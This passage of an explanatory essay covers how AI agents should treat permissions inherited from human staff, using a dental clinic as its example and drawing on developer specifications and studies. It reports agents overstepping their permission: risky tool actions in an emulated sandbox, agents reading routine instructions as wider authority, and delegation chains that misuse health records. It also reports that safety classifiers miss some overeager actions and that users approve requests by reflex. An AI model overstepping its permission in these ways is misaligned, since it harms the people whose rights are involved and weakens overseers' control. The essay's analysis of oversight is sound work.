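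However, almost no one who gave permission before 2023 foresaw an AI, so the rule would require the AI to ask about nearly everything. Some questions can't wait. Suppose a patient rings at nine in the evening because her gum is still bleeding after an extraction. The AI needs to open her file to see whether she takes blood thinners, but the clinic's permission to consult that file never mentioned AI. Trying to reach the manager, who has gone home, would delay help while the patient is bleeding.

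### What developers tell their models

AI companies now publish instructions on this subject, and most of them combine the rules. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required an assistant with a complex task to work within a "scope of autonomy" shared with the user. The scope had to cover which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, how much time, money and data it could use, and when it had to stop for approval. Every scope also needed a shutdown timer, after which the assistant had to stop until someone confirmed a new scope.

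In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks once whether this is right. Within that agreed scope, it should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. It must ask before going beyond the scope, even if it thinks doing so would be in the user's interest. Any other agents it brings in must keep to the same scope and obey later changes, including an order to stop.

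This works well for a new task, because the assistant and the user can agree on the scope at the start. An inherited permission has no record of such an agreement. The patient's remark in 2023 contained no budget, timer or list of approved tools, so the clinic would have to write a scope for the AI no wider than what she said.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, but must remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Some of the differences do affect how a model should read a permission:

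- OpenAI moved the duty to control side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice.
- A model should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.
- A model may help a user reflect on a choice, but should not treat its own prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

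The last of these matters most when an AI replaces a human, because even if a model correctly predicts that the patient would agree to AI calls, she has not agreed to them.

The new version also gives more guidance on using what a model remembers. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of its examples. A user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, then in another conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant. ChatGPT has access to the information and might think it explains the request well, but it must leave the pregnancy out because she confided it for a different purpose.

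Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, an approval relayed by an agent without the authority to give it counts only as a report that someone approved. Authority to approve doesn't grow as it passes down a chain of agents. If a scheduling agent tells the clinic's AI that "the pharmacy is fine with this", the AI has learned only that the scheduling agent believes so, and it should check before doing anything serious or irreversible. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time during a long task, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working in the meantime, such as making choices that people can easily reverse, and to pause just before a destructive step.

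Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct of September 2026 is stricter. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

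Some protection comes from the product rather than the model. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run continuously and work across the apps a user connects. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own, and lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. An older paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, points out that several parties can prevent the same mistake. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the company that deployed it could have required explicit approval for each action, and the user could have declined to give it purchasing authority.

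### Obedience without thought

An agent can also go wrong by obeying too readily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* borrows the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, the zone is roughly everything that their safety training and system instructions don't forbid.

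The zone becomes more dangerous when tasks pass through several agents. Suppose the manager asks one agent to fill the clinic's empty slots this week. That agent asks a second for a list of patients "likely to accept", and the second asks a third to search the records for people with stained teeth. Each request looks harmless to the agent that receives it, but the last one uses health records for sales, which the manager never asked for. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an agent notices when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and then challenges it or asks a human.

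The paper also recommends stricter controls on actions that can't be undone. Drafting an email needs less authority than sending it, and flagging a database entry needs less than deleting it. This distinction is useful for inherited permissions, because an agent unsure about one can often do the reversible part of the task first. The clinic's AI could prepare an order for the pharmacy and leave it for the manager to send.

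### Agents that do too much, and people who approve too quickly

How often agents exceed their permission depends on the model and the task. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 144 tasks involving 36 sets of tools, such as email and banking. The user's instructions were innocent but left out something important, so a careful agent would have checked before acting. One language model imitated the tools and another judged the results. Even the safest agent took a seriously risky action in 23.9% of cases. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures they examined would also have been failures in the real world.

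Those agents are now three years old. Current models are far more capable, but they don't necessarily overreach less, since a more capable agent can find more ways to finish a task. In October 2026 OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as wider permission than anyone had given them. Outsiders can't easily check how common this is, because OpenAI's published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec cover only text conversations, and it measures the behaviour of agents internally.

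Asking for approval helps only if people consider the question. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. This figure alone doesn't show whether users approve by reflex, because they may be reading each request carefully and finding that 93% are harmless. To measure reflexive approval, a researcher would need to include requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

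Anthropic built a classifier to make some of these decisions instead. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager, it missed 17%, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 52 cases show how well the classifier recognises overreach, but not how often overreach happens.

Better evidence of inattention comes from Android phones, which used to show a list of permissions before a user installed an app. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 more in a laboratory. Only 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. People installing a game may care less than people supervising an agent with access to a bank account, but they also see far fewer requests.

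OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec similarly warns that too narrow a scope can train users to confirm everything automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats this as a question about span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise well. Nobody knows how many agents a person can oversee before fatigue makes their approvals worthless, and the number is surely lower when mistakes are hard to see.

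### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule can help an agent decide when to ask. Let *q* be the chance that the grantor would object to the act, *L* the loss if the agent goes ahead and she does object, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay and the interruption. Going ahead without asking has an expected cost of *q* × *L*. Asking costs *c*, assuming that the grantor considers the question and the agent obeys her answer. The agent should therefore ask when

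*q* × *L* > *c*

or, equivalently, when *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. The figures in the following cases are invented.

The clinic thinks there is a 5% chance that a patient would object to a reminder call from an AI, and it estimates the cost of her annoyance at $2. Asking her first costs $0.50 in messages and staff time. The expected loss from not asking is only 0.05 × $2 = $0.10, so under the rule, it is better to call without asking. Asking would be worthwhile only if the chance of an objection exceeded 25%.

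Suppose a clinic manager has told an AI to have a patient's medicine ready by Friday, and the pharmacy has only a much more expensive brand. The AI estimates a 20% chance that the manager would object to buying it, in which case the clinic would lose $300. Messaging her first costs $4. The expected loss from buying without asking is 0.2 × $300 = $60, so the AI should ask. It should ask even if the chance of an objection is only 2%, because asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above $4/$300, or about 1.3%.

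The result for the reminder can change if one answer covers many calls. Suppose the AI will call each patient four times a year for five years. If a patient who dislikes the calls would put up with all twenty without complaining, the expected loss is 20 × $0.10 = $2, and asking at the start is worth $0.50. If she would complain during the first call and the AI would then stop, the expected loss is still only $0.10. Giving patients an easy way to object therefore reduces the need to ask first.

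Asking also protects people less when they approve without reading. If *r* is the chance that the person reads the question, asking prevents an expected loss of only *r* × *q* × *L*. For the twenty calls, if patients read such questions as rarely as the phone users read their permissions, this is 0.17 × $2 = $0.34, which is less than the cost of asking. The act is still just as risky, and a "yes" from someone who never read the question is weak evidence of her permission, so the clinic should ask fewer and clearer questions or not perform the act.

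The result also depends on whose losses the agent counts. If *L* includes only the clinic's losses, a patient's annoyance doesn't count until she leaves. The agent should count any loss the act would cause the person whose permission is in doubt.

### Acting without permission when no harm follows

A critic can object that this rule misunderstands permission. Someone who borrows a neighbour's bicycle without asking while she is away, and returns it undamaged, has done it no harm. He has still wronged her, because she had the right to decide who rides it. A rule that compares expected losses would let an agent do such things whenever the expected loss was small enough. It would even let the joyrider take the anarchist's car, because the anarchist would not object and *q* is therefore zero.

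The objection is sound. The chance that someone would object and the chance that she has not given permission are different quantities, and the rule measures only the first. An agent can repair this by adding a fixed constraint. It may then act without asking only if both of these are true:

1. on a reasonable reading, someone entitled to permit the act has permitted it; and
2. *q* × *L* is no greater than *c*.

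Suppose the practice next door has accidentally left its diary open on a network it shares with the clinic. The clinic's AI could look at the diary to see when the practices' shared X-ray room is free. It estimates a 10% chance that someone would object, which would cost the clinic $1, while asking first would cost $2. The expected loss from looking is $0.10, less than the cost of asking, so under the original rule the AI would look. Under the constraint, it must ask or leave the diary alone, because nobody has permitted the clinic to read it.

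The manager's instruction to have the medicine ready by Friday may well cover the expensive brand, so the act meets the first condition. Under the second condition, the AI should still check because a mistake would cost $300.

If an agent follows the constraint and asks each time in a thousand cases like the diary, it spends $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $100. A defender can reply that the spending also protects people's control over what belongs to them, which the calculation left out. The constraint also has a practical use, because the agent usually supplies *q* and *L* itself, and an agent trying to finish its task may underestimate both. It could also misread a permission, but other people can check a reading against the words more easily than they can check a guess about someone's feelings.

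If the AI didn't have permission to open the bleeding patient's file, few people would want it to obey that limit while she came to serious harm. Still, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made no exception for acts in the user's interest. This is understandable, because limits don't constrain an agent that may break them whenever it sees a good reason. A clinic can avoid most of the conflict by deciding in advance what the AI may open in an emergency and whom it must tell afterwards.

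### Questions to ask about an inherited permission

An agent that takes over a human's permission can check it with six questions. It makes sense to start with those that the records may answer and whose answers would make the others unnecessary.

1. **Expiry.** Is the permission still in force, or has the grantor withdrawn it, the task ended or the situation changed?
2. **Actor.** Did the grantor give it to a particular person, or to whoever does the job?
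3. **Purpose.** Is the agent acting for the purpose the grantor had in view?
4. **Manner.** Does the agent do the task in a way that the grantor ruled out, or that adds something new, such as a recording?
5. **Scale.** Would the agent do far more than a person could have done?
6. **Third parties.** Does the act also need the permission of someone for whom the grantor could not speak?

If an answer clearly shows that the permission doesn't cover the act, the agent should stop there and either get new permission or find another way. If an answer is doubtful, the agent lacks the reasonable reading that the constraint requires, so it should ask about that point. If all six answers are favourable, the agent should compare *q* × *L* with *c* to decide whether to check anyway.

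In variant (d), the AI uses the receptionist's login to enter the pharmacy's portal, for example to check whether a patient's medicine is ready.

| Question | What the AI finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The login still works, but the receptionist may have left | Over if she has gone, otherwise in force |
| Actor | The pharmacy issued the login to her by name | Doesn't cover the AI |
| Purpose | Checking on a prescription for a patient | Covered |
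| Manner | The AI reads the screen and may send images of it to its supplier | Doubtful |
| Scale | One check is ordinary, but a check every minute makes 1,440 a day | Covered only if the AI checks rarely |
| Third parties | The patient's medical information is on the page | Needs her permission, or another legal basis |

The AI should stop at the second question. It can still finish the manager's task by phoning the pharmacy, saying that it is an AI and asking what it is allowed to know. The manager could also ask the pharmacy to give the AI its own access, with a limit on how often it may check.

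Using the calculation alone, the AI might have decided differently. If it had estimated a 10% chance that the pharmacy would object, a $20 loss if it did, and a $5 cost of asking, the expected loss would have been $2, less than the cost of asking, so it would have logged in. If the pharmacy had instead issued the login for any of the clinic's staff to use, the second answer would have been doubtful, because an AI isn't obviously "staff", and the AI would have had to ask the pharmacy what it meant.

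### Whom to ask

An agent usually talks only to its user, who may not be the person whose permission it needs. A clinic manager, for example, can make decisions about the clinic's money and diary, but she can't authorize access to the pharmacy's portal or release the clinic from a promise of secrecy to a patient. If the AI asks her "May I log in to the pharmacy?" and she clicks yes, it has only confirmed that the clinic is willing, and it still needs the pharmacy's permission.

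An AI agent needs permission from the people its act would otherwise wrong, who are fewer than the people it affects. If the AI's reminders keep patients loyal to the clinic, the dentist across the street loses business, but he has no right to stop the clinic from contacting its own patients, so nobody needs his permission. The pharmacy does have rights over its portal, and the patient has rights over her medical information, so the agent needs their permission to use them.

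The agent shouldn't necessarily ask for the missing permission itself. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec rules out an assistant contacting a user's colleague on its own initiative to settle a quarrel between them, however helpful that might be. A message to a patient about her prescription can also reveal it to someone else, such as a husband who reads it on her phone. The agent should normally hold off on the act, tell the manager which person's permission is missing, and let her decide how to get it.

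This leaves it to the user to ask for consent, and she may have reasons not to. A manager who expects patients to refuse may instead tell the AI that they have all agreed. The AI can't always verify this, and neither could a receptionist. But it can extend Anthropic's rule about approvals relayed by other agents to people, and treat the manager's statement as a report that the patients agreed. That report is probably enough for a reminder call. Before sending a patient's records to an outside company, the AI should look for the consent in the patient's file and ask to see it if it isn't there.

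Sometimes nobody can ask the people affected. They may be unconscious, too young to decide, or too numerous to ask one by one. A parent or guardian can answer for a child. A clinic with 4,000 patients could announce the change and offer an easy way to refuse. That is reasonable for reminder calls that the patients' permission already arguably covers, but it is not enough for a use that their permission plainly leaves out, because a patient who never saw the announcement hasn't agreed to anything.
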